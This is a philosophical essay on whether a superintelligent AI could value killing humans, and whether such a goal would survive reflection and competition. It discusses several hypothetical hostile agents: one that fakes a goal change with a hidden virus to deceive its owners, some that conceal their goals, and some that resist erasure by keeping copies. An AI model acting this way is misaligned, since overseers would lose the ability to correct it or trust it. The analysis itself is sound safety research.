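Hume thought that no belief moves anyone to act without an accompanying desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that an antibiotic cures a certain infection but has no inclination to take it. To be inclined to take it, she must also think that she has the infection, and either want a cure or judge that she ought to treat it. If Hume is right about moral beliefs too, a killer who believed that killing was wrong would stop only if it also wanted to avoid doing wrong.

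Hume's view is probably still dominant, according to the entry. One argument for it is that if beliefs were enough to motivate, we would expect people with the same beliefs to have the same motives. But many prominent philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, reject the view. Some hold that believing one ought to keep a promise is enough to move a person, at least a little. Others hold that the belief first produces a desire, which then moves the person. In *Moral judgment and motivation*, May (2012) points out that Hume's opponents often accept that a desire comes before every normal action, but deny that it has to come before the belief about what one ought to do. The question for us is therefore whether the belief that killing is wrong could create a wish to stop in a mind that had none before.

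Bostrom thinks that Hume's view would support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. He gives three reasons. First, a strong enough desire could override the motive such a belief produced. A mind that believed killing was wrong would still kill if its desire for deaths was stronger than the motive from that belief. Second, a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of this kind. Third, someone might build a system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires, but still searched effectively for ways to reach a given goal.

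The first reason is strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motives do not ordinarily override all others. The entry's example of the opposite view is Plato's, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him. In Plato's *Republic*, philosopher-kings who know the Form of the Good will pursue it whatever else they are inclined to do, so the city can trust them with unchecked power. Mackie thought that objective values would need to have this effect on everyone who knew them, and concluded that no objective values exist. A moral belief with a weaker effect would give a mind that valued killing a reason to hesitate, but might not stop it.

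### Irrational or unintelligent?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He cares about pain and pleasure on every other day in the normal way, and when a Tuesday arrives he minds what happens to him that day. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one next Wednesday, although he knows exactly how much each would hurt. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational.

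Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether Parfit is right that the man is irrational, because the man could be intelligent either way. He could be excellent at comparing surgeons, predicting waiting times and getting the Tuesday appointment. A wish for human deaths could likewise be irrational in Parfit's sense without making the agent any worse at planning them. To show that no intelligent agent could have such a wish, a critic would have to show that whatever makes the wish irrational also damages the agent's ability to predict and plan.

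The philosopher Sharon Street argues that the man need not be irrational if he stays indifferent on Tuesdays themselves. He would feel the pain but remain calm, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he would hardly suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that this man has a fairly ordinary preference for having his pains on days when they don't make him suffer. To separate this preference from true indifference to Tuesdays, the essay describes a machine that will either give him intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe that it is Wednesday, or give him moderate suffering on Wednesday. He would choose Tuesday only if he were truly indifferent to what happened on that day, and according to the essay, that indifference is as irrational as ever.

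Street's version of the man shows that a seemingly senseless preference can be ordinary once we know what the experience is like for the agent. The same could be true of some apparent wishes for human deaths. But the dispute is about whether the man's preference makes sense, and he could schedule his operations equally well whether or not it does.

### An argument from moral truth

Several well-known views about morality seem to imply that a superintelligence would have to be moral. The mathematician Olle Häggström described the combination in 2018, and the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines it. Applied to killing, the argument goes as follows:

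1. There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. This view is called moral realism.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. One of them is that it is wrong to kill humans for the sake of killing them.
4. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence would have some motivation not to kill humans for the sake of killing them.

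Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65.35% of metaethicists (philosophers who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while 25.88% favoured anti-realism. On a separate question, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% favoured externalism, the view that a moral judgement need not motivate. If answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would have favoured both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The share of philosophers who hold a view is only weak evidence that it is true.

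Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the fourth premise. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Even if all the premises are true, they establish only "some motivation", which a strong wish for deaths could outweigh. The conclusion is also about what the agent would be moved to do, and an agent can have a hostile terminal goal without ever acting on it. Moral knowledge would rule out the goal itself only if it removed the wish, and internalism does not imply that it would.

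### What internalism rules out

Dung has a different reply, which he thinks works even against the strong form of internalism. He starts with the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives her friends good moral advice, but never feels any motivation to follow it herself. Strong internalists accept that there could be such a person. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. She may use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or she may lack moral concepts altogether.

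Bromwich (2013) describes internalism as capturing the common thought that motivation is the test of whether someone really judges an act to be right. But this test only settles how we should describe an agent, and doesn't give the agent any motivation to act morally. If a superintelligence announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting".

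A realist could answer that such a machine would not be a superintelligence, because it would lack moral knowledge. The dispute is then about the second premise, and the realist has to show that the missing knowledge is part of what makes a mind powerful. The machine could already know which acts people call wrong, how they would react to them and which moral arguments would persuade them. It is hard to see how a lack of sincere disapproval would make its plans for killing people fail. Bostrom similarly says that an agent might be flawless at choosing means to its ends but lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts.

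### Moral and mathematical truths

Some realists defend the second premise by comparing morality with mathematics. We know by reasoning that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though evolution shaped our minds for survival and reproduction. A mind capable of defeating humanity would presumably know a great deal of mathematics. If we find moral truths by reasoning too, it would be strange for such a mind to miss all of them. Realists can add that being able to imagine a brilliant mind that wants only deaths proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant astronomer who thinks the Earth is flat, and we don't expect one to exist.

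This is a serious argument, but an agent can usually discover its mistakes in mathematics. If it thinks 7 times 8 is 54, it will eventually contradict itself or make a false prediction, such as how much fuel it needs for a trip. An agent that values human deaths need not do either. If reasoning only removes contradictions and false predictions, it might leave that agent's values unchanged.

The realist has to say that reasoning does more than this. Perhaps it lets us see directly that some things are not worth wanting, just as many people see that pain is no less bad on a Tuesday. That may be true, but the comparison with mathematics doesn't establish it. At most, the comparison supports the claim that the mind would know the moral truth. An externalist could accept this and still think the mind might not care about that truth.

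Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that there is a realistic possibility that a superintelligence could not act because the goals it might adopt conflict with one another, though he draws no firm conclusion. If he is right, moral reasoning might leave a mind that wants to kill people unable to act, rather than change its goal.

Depending on what the moral truth is, knowing it could rule out a hostile terminal goal without making anyone safer. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a case from Bostrom's later work in which the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would rearrange as much matter as possible into whatever form produces the most pleasure. Human brains are not that form, so it would kill everyone. It would not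 value the deaths, which would be a by-product of doing what was right.

### Does acting commit an agent to valuing others?

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a moral conclusion without assuming any moral truths. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all is logically committed to respecting other agents. An agent that wants to gas a town needs freedom and some minimum of well-being, because it can do nothing if someone locks it up or destroys it. Since it values its purpose, it has to regard these conditions as necessary goods. Gewirth thought that it must then claim a right to them, which means claiming that others ought not to take them away. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes. He concluded that it must grant the same right to the townspeople, who are also agents with purposes, and that it would contradict itself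 by gassing them. He called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency, which tells every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of those it affects as well as its own.

If Gewirth's argument worked, it would apply to agents with any goal, including killing people. Critics have focused on the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it on the board. Likewise, the killer could see people who try to stop it as obstacles without thinking those people are doing anything wrong. If it never claims a right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to anyone else. Even if Gewirth was right about the contradiction, that would show the killer is irrational, as Parfit's man may be, but an irrational killer could still be good at killing.

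Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, gives a different argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She thinks the answer depends on how they see themselves, for example as mothers or citizens. These roles give them reasons only because they are the kind of being that needs reasons to act and live, so they must value being that kind of being. To extend the argument to other people, Korsgaard claims that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be purely private. If someone begs us to stop hurting them, we cannot hear the words as mere noise, and she thinks we cannot treat their reasons as irrelevant to us either.

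Korsgaard, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people and other animals "can tell us what to do and make us do it". According to the entry, most philosophers find this idea elusive, even those who sympathise with her approach. A killer could understand a plea for mercy, but it might use the plea to locate the speaker.

David Enoch raised a more general problem for arguments of this kind in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if being an agent in the full sense commits one to certain values, someone could still ask why they should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without that commitment. Korsgaard's defenders may reply that we cannot choose to stop being agents, since choosing is something agents do. That may be a good answer for humans, but a planning program that never reflects on its goal would not have to make that choice, and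 it could kill people whether or not philosophers counted it as an agent.

### Wanting what seems good

In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan declares "Evil be thou my Good". Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone could mean this. Plato, Aristotle and Kant all thought that whenever we act intentionally, we see our action as good. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?* (Fremstedal, 2019) defends this view, known as the guise of the good, against recent critics. If it is true, nobody could want human deaths without seeing something good about them.

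Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* revived the idea in the twentieth century, gave the example of someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he cannot say what makes the mud desirable, we don't understand what he means by wanting it. A bare wish for human deaths may seem equally unintelligible.

Anscombe thought that Satan could pass this test. If asked what was good about being bad, he could answer that goodness was slavish and that evil kept his will free. On her reading, he values his own liberty and does evil because it is a form of defiance. Like the fanatic who kills at his god's command, he therefore has no hostile terminal goal.

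David Velleman objects that this turns Satan into "just another well-intended fool". In his view, which Fremstedal quotes, the real Satan desires what he correctly thinks is unworthy of approval. Velleman also describes someone so embittered by a profound disappointment that he says "to hell with it all" and resolves never to do anything good again. Fremstedal replies that people can only be disappointed if they have lost something they thought was good, so such a person did not start out diabolic. He also cites Sergio Tenenbaum, who observes that Satan shows no fondness for foul-tasting food or badly played music, though he should if badness itself attracted him.

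Philosophers still disagree about whether someone can do evil because it is evil. Holmen argues that nothing in human agency rules out this "diabolic evil". In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz defends the guise of the good but tries to explain actions that seem to conflict with it. Fremstedal notes that Velleman's claim is about what agency allows, and that diabolic agents could be possible in theory even if none exist.

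An agent with a hostile terminal goal could regard human deaths as good in themselves, in the way that many people regard friendship. It would then satisfy the guise of the good. It need not be diabolic, because it need not think that the deaths are bad or have any views about evil. Excluding such an agent would require the much stronger claim that human deaths could never seem good to any mind. Anscombe's example of wanting a saucer of mud gives this claim some support, because we struggle to understand an agent that can say nothing more about why it wants something. But explanations of what we want have to end somewhere, and they may end in a different place for a mind unlike ours.

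It is also unclear what "seeming good" means for a machine. If it means only that the machine ranks an outcome highly, then deaths automatically seem good to any planner that seeks them. If it means something more, such a planner might not count as acting intentionally, but it could still release lethal gas.

### Does learning bring morality with it?

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that intelligence and morality might develop together. A child learns to notice which features of a situation are evidence for a belief and which matter morally, such as someone being in pain. If both abilities have a common origin, a machine that learned enough to become very intelligent would also become sensitive to moral features. Dung quotes him as saying this sensitivity might be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of the machine's other abilities. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive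 deficits of psychopaths, who typically have little empathy or guilt.

Railton does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral, so his view is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. But it does affect the likelihood claim, because if moral learning is hard to separate from general learning, superintelligent killers could be possible but rare.

Dung replies that this confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation. A superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it ought to do, yet have no interest in doing it. He thinks a challenge to Bostrom's thesis would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have or learn certain skills. This is a good reply if Railton means only that intelligent systems will learn to recognise what matters morally. It is weaker if responding to pain includes being moved by it, because then Railton is saying that learning shapes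 the goals as well. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its training rewarded.

Research on whether psychopaths can tell right from wrong is mixed. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders were worse than others at distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to treat both as seriously wrong, perhaps to make a good impression. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) reduced this incentive by telling prisoners in advance how many acts on a list other people considered morally wrong. Overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well the prisoners identified those acts. This result fits Dung's picture of people who know what is wrong and don't care.

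Blair's finding would not be enough for Railton's argument even if it were confirmed. It links a lack of concern for others to poor moral judgement, but Railton needs a link to poor reasoning in general. A link in humans might also depend on how human children learn, and it would then be weak evidence about a mind that learned differently.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for worrying about superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about general intelligence, the sort humans have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at pursuing a given goal.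 If they are right, we cannot combine the premises to conclude that AI threatens humanity.

Müller and Cannon illustrate general intelligence with an adult playing chess against a young child. The adult can look beyond the board, decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. A chess program that cannot look beyond the board is no danger to anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that people might switch it off, or that more computing power would help it win. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can realise this could not also realise that some things matter more than winning.

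Müller and Cannon make the same point with an imaginary, extremely capable Go program. Those who fear such a program expect it to think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not to think that killing all humans would be bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought and not the second.

Häggström answers that the program could have both thoughts, in the sense of considering whether each is true, without accepting both. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Whether killing everyone has "negative utility" depends on what utility measures. If it measures games of Go won, and killing everyone leaves that number unchanged, its utility is zero. The program could also agree that killing everyone would break the Ten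 Commandments, and reply that it cares only about Go. Häggström suspects that every part of intelligence serves some goal.

He admits that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that a mind can have winning at Go as a stable final goal, which someone who believed in motivating moral truths would deny. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge that they could well be wrong somewhere.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples helps decide between these views. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may even decide to lose a battle. The general thinks more broadly, but she still gives up the battle to win the war. A superintelligent killer could be equally flexible, abandoning one massacre because another would kill more people, without ever asking whether it should want people dead.

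Humans do sometimes question their own goals, as Müller and Cannon stress, and it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence could not. But a mind that can question a goal may still decide to keep it. To rule out a superintelligence that values killing humans for its own sake, Müller and Cannon would need to show that it would actually question that goal, and that it could not do so and still want people dead.

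### What would make a superintelligent killer impossible

Moral knowledge could make a hostile terminal goal impossible in a superintelligence only if there were objective moral truths that condemned wanting humans dead for its own sake. Every mind with enough skill at prediction and planning would have to learn these truths and care about them. That caring would also have to remove the wish for deaths. If it only outweighed the wish, the superintelligence would never kill for the sake of killing, but it would still value the deaths.

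Other arguments avoid some of these premises. Gewirth and Korsgaard argue that acting commits an agent to valuing others. Even if either is right, that would rule out a goal of killing humans only if no capable planner could ignore the commitment. The "guise of the good" thesis would rule out the goal if human deaths could not seem good to any mind and nothing could plan well without seeing its aims as good. Railton's view would rule it out if "not easily removed" were strengthened to "never absent".

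To rule out such a goal, each route needs a claim that holds for every possible superintelligence, and none of the arguments above establishes one. A claim that held for most superintelligences would still matter, because it would make those that value killing humans less common. Häggström is sceptical that the moral truths exist and would have the required effect, but he thinks we should give the idea some probability. Doing so lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence, though not to zero.

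## Would a goal of killing humans survive reflection and competition?

A mind that starts out wanting people dead might later rewrite that goal, or lose out to rivals that want other things. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that can examine and change its own goals keeps it. There is a simple argument that most terminal goals are stable in this sense, and it applies to murderous goals as well as kind ones.

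### The Gandhi pill

Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to commit murder. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. If he takes it, he will act on that desire, and more people will die. He has to judge this outcome by the values he has before he takes the pill, and by those values it is terrible, so he refuses.

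Suppose someone offers a hostile agent a pill that would make it kind. The agent expects to kill 1,000 people if it refuses and nobody if it accepts. Its utility function counts deaths, so refusing scores 1,000 and accepting scores 0. The agent may know that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but its present utility function gives that gladness no weight.

The argument applies only to an agent that chooses actions by their expected consequences, understands how its goals affect what it will do later, and cares about what happens after its goals change. An agent that cared only about the next five minutes would have no reason to refuse a pill that would change its goals tomorrow.

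Bostrom stresses that the argument covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent will routinely change its other goals as it learns more. The strategic agent in the paperclip factory would stop wanting to kill once its factory was safe, but the hostile agent would not. Bostrom also thinks a software agent can care more about keeping its goals than about surviving, since it can copy itself. A hostile program might let its owners delete it if a copy with the same goal was running elsewhere.

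Arbital points out that even an agent that wants to keep its goal may not understand its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing that goal. For example, an agent that wanted to kill humans could rewrite its memory and accidentally damage the part that recognises them. To protect its goal, it would have to become very skilled at modifying itself or avoid doing so.

Humans don't fit the argument neatly, because we often let our values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because we don't know exactly what our values are. He also describes people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Their choice resembles taking the pill, except that they may already want to become someone who cares about another person, in which case the change serves a value they have. A hostile agent with no such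 value wouldn't have that reason to change.

### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might want others to trust it, or know that others have preferences about its goals. It might have a goal about its own goals, like a killer that also wants to become compassionate. Finally, storing part of a utility function might use more resources than it is worth. For example, a killer that had left Earth forever might delete its wish for human deaths to free up memory.

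The most important cases involve other agents. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old one better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. Suppose a hostile AI runs on an army's computers and its owners can inspect its goals. If it keeps its present goal, it has a 90% chance of being erased before it kills anyone and a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, so it expects to kill 100 on average. If it rewrites itself to want only the deaths of enemy soldiers, its owners will leave it running and it expects to kill 300. It makes the change because 300 deaths serve its original goal better than 100.

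A promise to spare civilians would not be enough, because Miller and colleagues explain that a promise is not credible if the agent will later have no reason to keep it. Once the owners had given the AI control of its weapons, killing civilians would again be its best option. Rewriting the AI's goal would remove its reason to kill them. The AI would do even better if it could fake the change, for instance by hiding a virus that would later restore its old goal. Its owners should expect this and demand evidence that is hard to fake.

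The same reasoning can lead an agent with no hostile goal to adopt one. Miller and colleagues quote the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who suggested that an agent might "add a term which encourages revenge even if it is costly" to its utility function and show it to a potential attacker. If a human attacked anyway, the agent would want to hurt that person as an end in itself, even though it had adopted the goal only as a deterrent.

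Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make lots of green paperclips to hurt it, which is what its original goal called for. A mind that valued killing humans could likewise make itself dread the deaths of left-handed people, in the hope that its enemies would start killing them. Changing a hostile goal therefore doesn't necessarily make people safer, even if the new goal sounds kind.

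A series of goal changes can also leave an agent with a goal it would originally have hated. We can adapt an example from Miller and colleagues about paperclips and thumbtacks. A killer allies itself with a paperclip maximiser, and to make the alliance trustworthy, each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to deaths and half to paperclips. They then meet a stronger agent that wants paperclips and wants humans to live, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because their mixed utility function values the paperclips all three could make together more than the deaths they would give up. The killer has approved both changes and is now a protector of humans. It could have avoided this by making itself refuse any later change that was bad by its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

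These examples concern an agent that needs something from others. A dominant agent needs nothing from humans, so such needs would influence a killer's goals most before it became dominant. Miller and colleagues add that even a dominant agent might expect to meet powerful strangers from elsewhere in the universe, who could judge it by how it had treated life on Earth.

### Farming, finishing and having enough

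A killer's behavior over time depends on its exact goal. Suppose an agent wants to maximize the number of people it personally kills, and it controls a town of 1,000 where births exceed natural deaths by ten a year. Killing everyone at once would give it a total of 1,000, but killing ten people a year would keep the population steady and bring the total past 1,000 after a century. The agent therefore has a reason to feed people, treat their diseases and encourage them to have children.

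But living people may escape or fight back. Suppose that each year, after the killings, there is a 5% chance that the townspeople overthrow the agent. It can then expect 20 years of killing, or 200 deaths. It would do better by killing all 1,000 immediately. Farming beats an immediate massacre only if the yearly risk is below 1%. Resistance could therefore make this agent more dangerous in the short run, unless people can stop it.

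An agent that counts deaths from any cause might never kill anyone. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so it could raise its total by encouraging births. It might fight a plague that killed people before they could have children, though it would oppose a cure for ageing. Its goal meets the definition of a hostile terminal goal, but for a long time its behaviour could be hard to distinguish from that of a government that wanted a larger population.

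An agent that wants a world without humans has no reason to farm them. It could achieve its goal by killing everyone or stopping all births, but it might stay active afterward. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only 32 paperclips and has already made them. If it had nothing better to do, it could keep gathering resources to check that there really were 32. An agent that wanted no humans could likewise search for hidden bunkers and frozen embryos, or travel through space looking for people who had left. It would also have a reason to guard Earth against anyone who might bring humans back.

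An agent might instead kill because it enjoys killing, though strictly speaking it would then value its own enjoyment rather than people's deaths. Suppose its first killing gives it 10 units of pleasure, and each later one gives half as much as the one before. The sixth would give only about 0.3 units, and the total could never reach 20. The agent would then stop as soon as something else was more fun, unless its appetite for killing came back, as hunger does. If pleasure was all it wanted, it would also accept a pill that made it enjoy chess as much as killing, because chess is safer. The Gandhi argument gives it a reason to preserve its wish for pleasure, but not its taste for killing.

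People would try to stop any of these agents once they detected it, so each one has a reason to hide its goal, make a deal or change what it wants. The farmer could offer to kill only prisoners already sentenced to death. The agent that enjoys killing might settle for a convincing simulation. The agent that wants a world without humans has the least to offer, although it might accept a slow decline in births if it would otherwise be defeated.

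How well an agent can hide its goals depends on how well others can read them. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell, visible to everyone, that makes its caster tell the truth. If people could cast it before a business deal or a trial, anyone who declined would look dishonest. Similarly, if AIs could prove what they wanted, one that wanted to kill humans would attract suspicion by keeping its goals private.

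### What counts as human, and what counts as dead?

The pill argument also assumes that an agent can tell whether a future version of itself would have the same goal. This is difficult if the agent's concepts change as it learns. Suppose a killer starts out believing that people are dead when their hearts stop. It then learns that surgeons can stop and restart a heart, so some of the people it counted as dead are alive. It changes its definition of death to "impossible to revive". Later it learns that a machine could one day rebuild a person from a detailed brain scan. It now has to decide whether victims whose scans survive are dead, and its original goal didn't distinguish between victims with scans and victims without them.

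The word "human" raises similar problems. The killer might wonder whether it includes embryos, genetically altered descendants or a simulation of someone's brain. It will want to destroy the computers running simulated people if it decides they count, and it may ignore our altered descendants if it decides that only unaltered members of our species do.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor uses changes like these to argue against the no-added-difficulty claim. More intelligent agents tend to have more realistic theories of what exists, and a utility function has to refer to things in some such theory. Improving the theory therefore affects the goal, so intelligence and goals are correlated. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old utility function over to a new theory, and doubts that there is one. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to fit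 its new concepts, but an agent that wants to preserve its goal still has to choose between several possible translations.

This difficulty is real, but it matters less for people alive today than for unusual cases. Under almost any reasonable revision of "human" and "dead", a person whose body had been burned without any record of their brain would still count as a dead human. A mind with this goal could be unsure how to classify brain scans and still be sure that a massacre would kill humans. Its concepts would have to change much more drastically before it lost interest in killing ordinary people.

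### Do goals and beliefs come apart?

Taylor's broader view, the obliqueness thesis, is that intelligence tends to change agents' values without making them all converge. She rejects both the view that goals are basically independent of intelligence and the view, which she calls diagonality, that all agents approach the same final goals as they become more intelligent. She also thinks that we cannot neatly divide an agent into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed.

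One of her arguments starts from the fact that perfectly consistent choice takes too much computing power in a complex world. A less intelligent killer might therefore prefer attacking Paris to attacking Rome, Rome to London, and London to Paris. Someone could exploit it by charging a small fee for each switch, leaving it with the same target and less money. A more intelligent killer would tend to notice the loop and remove it. Doing so would change its preferences, which counts against the idea that any goal is equally easy to combine with any level of intelligence. But the killer could remove the loop by ranking the three cities and still want to attack one of them.

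Taylor also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behavior. Suppose a killer thinks that calm and windy weather are equally likely. Releasing gas would kill 100 people in calm weather and 20 in wind, while poisoning a well would kill 50 either way. The killer chooses gas because it expects 60 deaths from gas and 50 from poison. A second killer that thinks calm weather is twice as likely as wind, but cares only half as much about deaths in calm weather, would make the same choice.

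| Killer | Chance of calm | Value of a death in calm weather | Value of a death in wind | Score for gas | Score for poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 40 | 33⅓ |

Each of the second killer's scores is two-thirds of the first killer's, and this would be true of any plan we added to the table, so the two will always make the same choice. Taylor reasons that if beliefs change with intelligence, and we can describe the same behavior with different mixtures of beliefs and values, we shouldn't expect values to be independent of intelligence either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument about consistency. Someone could reply that an agent may still store its values separately, even if we can't work them out from its choices.

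She also thinks reflection leads agents to treat similar things alike. For example, someone who thinks about personal identity may decide that an exact copy of a person matters as much as the original. Such reasoning might lead a kind agent to care about more people, but it might also lead one that values killing to target more people.

Taylor says her thesis does not imply that superintelligent AIs will be good. In a comment, the researcher Wei Dai replied that if mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, which values they have matters as much as ever. Obliqueness makes it less certain that a mind with the goal of killing humans will keep exactly that goal, but gives us little reason to expect a new goal to be better for us.

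### The price of a goal that anyone can swap

*Orthogonality is expensive* (Beren, 2023) makes a more practical case against separating goals from skills. A fully separable agent, like the factory program with its swappable utility function, has to work out the consequences of its options again at every step. This takes so much computation that engineers often train a policy directly instead. The system then learns what to do in familiar situations, much as a tennis player learns to return a serve without calculating the ball's path.

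This saves time but makes the system less flexible. A policy that works well for one reward may work very badly for another, and the system may have learned only the facts that served its original reward. For example, a program trained to run a factory might contain information about wire but not about lungs.

Beren describes full separation as one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. We don't know how steep that trade-off is for very capable systems. A few general agents might be able to pursue almost anything if flexibility reduces efficiency only a little, but there might be a huge number of specialists if it reduces efficiency a lot. The trade-off weakens the argument that a designer could simply swap one utility function for another. It also counts against the no-added-difficulty claim if that claim is about practical designs. But a killer is still possible, since someone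 could train a system to kill from the beginning.

Reflective stability also depends on whether an agent's goals are mixed with its skills. An agent that wants to kill humans but has no separate utility function has no single part to inspect or protect, so its goal might change by accident whenever it learned something new. The goal would also be hard to remove deliberately. If it was bound up with thousands of useful habits, removing it might make the agent much less capable, which would give the agent another reason to resist.

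### What competition would favour

Even if an agent protects its goal successfully, agents with different goals may outcompete it. Miller and colleagues describe a group of equally matched AIs in which any that falls slightly behind dies. Each AI gives a share p of its utility function to being a good ally, a frightening enemy or whatever else makes others treat it well, and the remaining 1 − p to its original goal. If a higher p brings in more resources, an AI with a p of 0.5 will lose to one with 0.51, which will lose to one with 0.52. In the end p approaches 1 for all the survivors, unless they can agree on a limit and enforce it.

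An AI that wanted to kill humans and survived this process would hardly value their deaths any more. But even a slight preference for those deaths can matter if killing doesn't interfere with the AI's other goals. An AI with 1% of its original desire left might still kill people when it had no other use for them and nobody objected.

The philosopher Nick Land goes further and argues that intelligence itself becomes the goal. Agents seek survival, resources and greater ability as means to other goals, but in his view these means become ends in themselves. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, develops this into an argument about natural selection. A superintelligence that wants paperclips has to keep the concept "paperclip" coherent as its understanding of physics changes, resist modifications that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself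 against rivals that directly seek greater capability. All this takes effort, so the rivals should have an advantage over time.

A wish for human deaths would seem to have the same disadvantage, and to make enemies as well. But the size of the disadvantage is unclear, since a killer can study physics without valuing intelligence for its own sake. The essay replies that this doesn't tell us which motives will last through unexpected changes, which is true but leaves the result of the competition open. One commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might defeat a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

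The essay calls lock-in "the real crux". An agent with a pointless goal might only have to win once, because it could then prevent rivals from appearing. The essay's answer is that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats, and that these tasks would keep rewarding intelligence. This shows that the winner would need to stay intelligent, but not that it would have to give up its goal, since it could do all of this to protect a world without humans.

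The author also doubts that an agent thoughtful enough to conquer the world could fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training. But an agent could notice this and not mind, just as many parents know that evolution gave them their love for their children and keep loving them anyway.

Competition might even produce a wish to kill. The essay claims that under selection, things first pursued as means can become ends. If that happens to curiosity and the pursuit of resources, it could also happen to destroying rivals, who might include humans. The essay acknowledges that "no love for humans follows" from its argument, and that the argument would be weaker if self-modifying systems protected arbitrary goals, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that sought intelligence.

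### Values as a filter for what matters

Taylor, Beren and the April essay give no reason to expect kindness from an intelligent machine. Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is more optimistic about language models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August 2026 paper. He argues that a mind needs values to think effectively, because they direct its attention. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities.

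In Heylighen's view, animals solve this problem with many evolved values, such as hunger and fear, which partly conflict. Language models solve it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they pick up human values along with human knowledge. If someone asked a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, he thinks it would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in human common sense suggests doing so. An AI with only one goal would lack this guidance and have to search through an impossibly large number of plans.

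A filter for what matters can serve a single goal, though he is right that no mind can consider everything. To win, chess programs ignore most possible moves and use estimates of who is ahead to find the promising ones. A killer could learn in the same way which facts were relevant to killing. A hostile terminal goal also doesn't have to be an agent's only goal. A mind could have hunger, fear, curiosity and a wish for human deaths, each directing its attention to different things.

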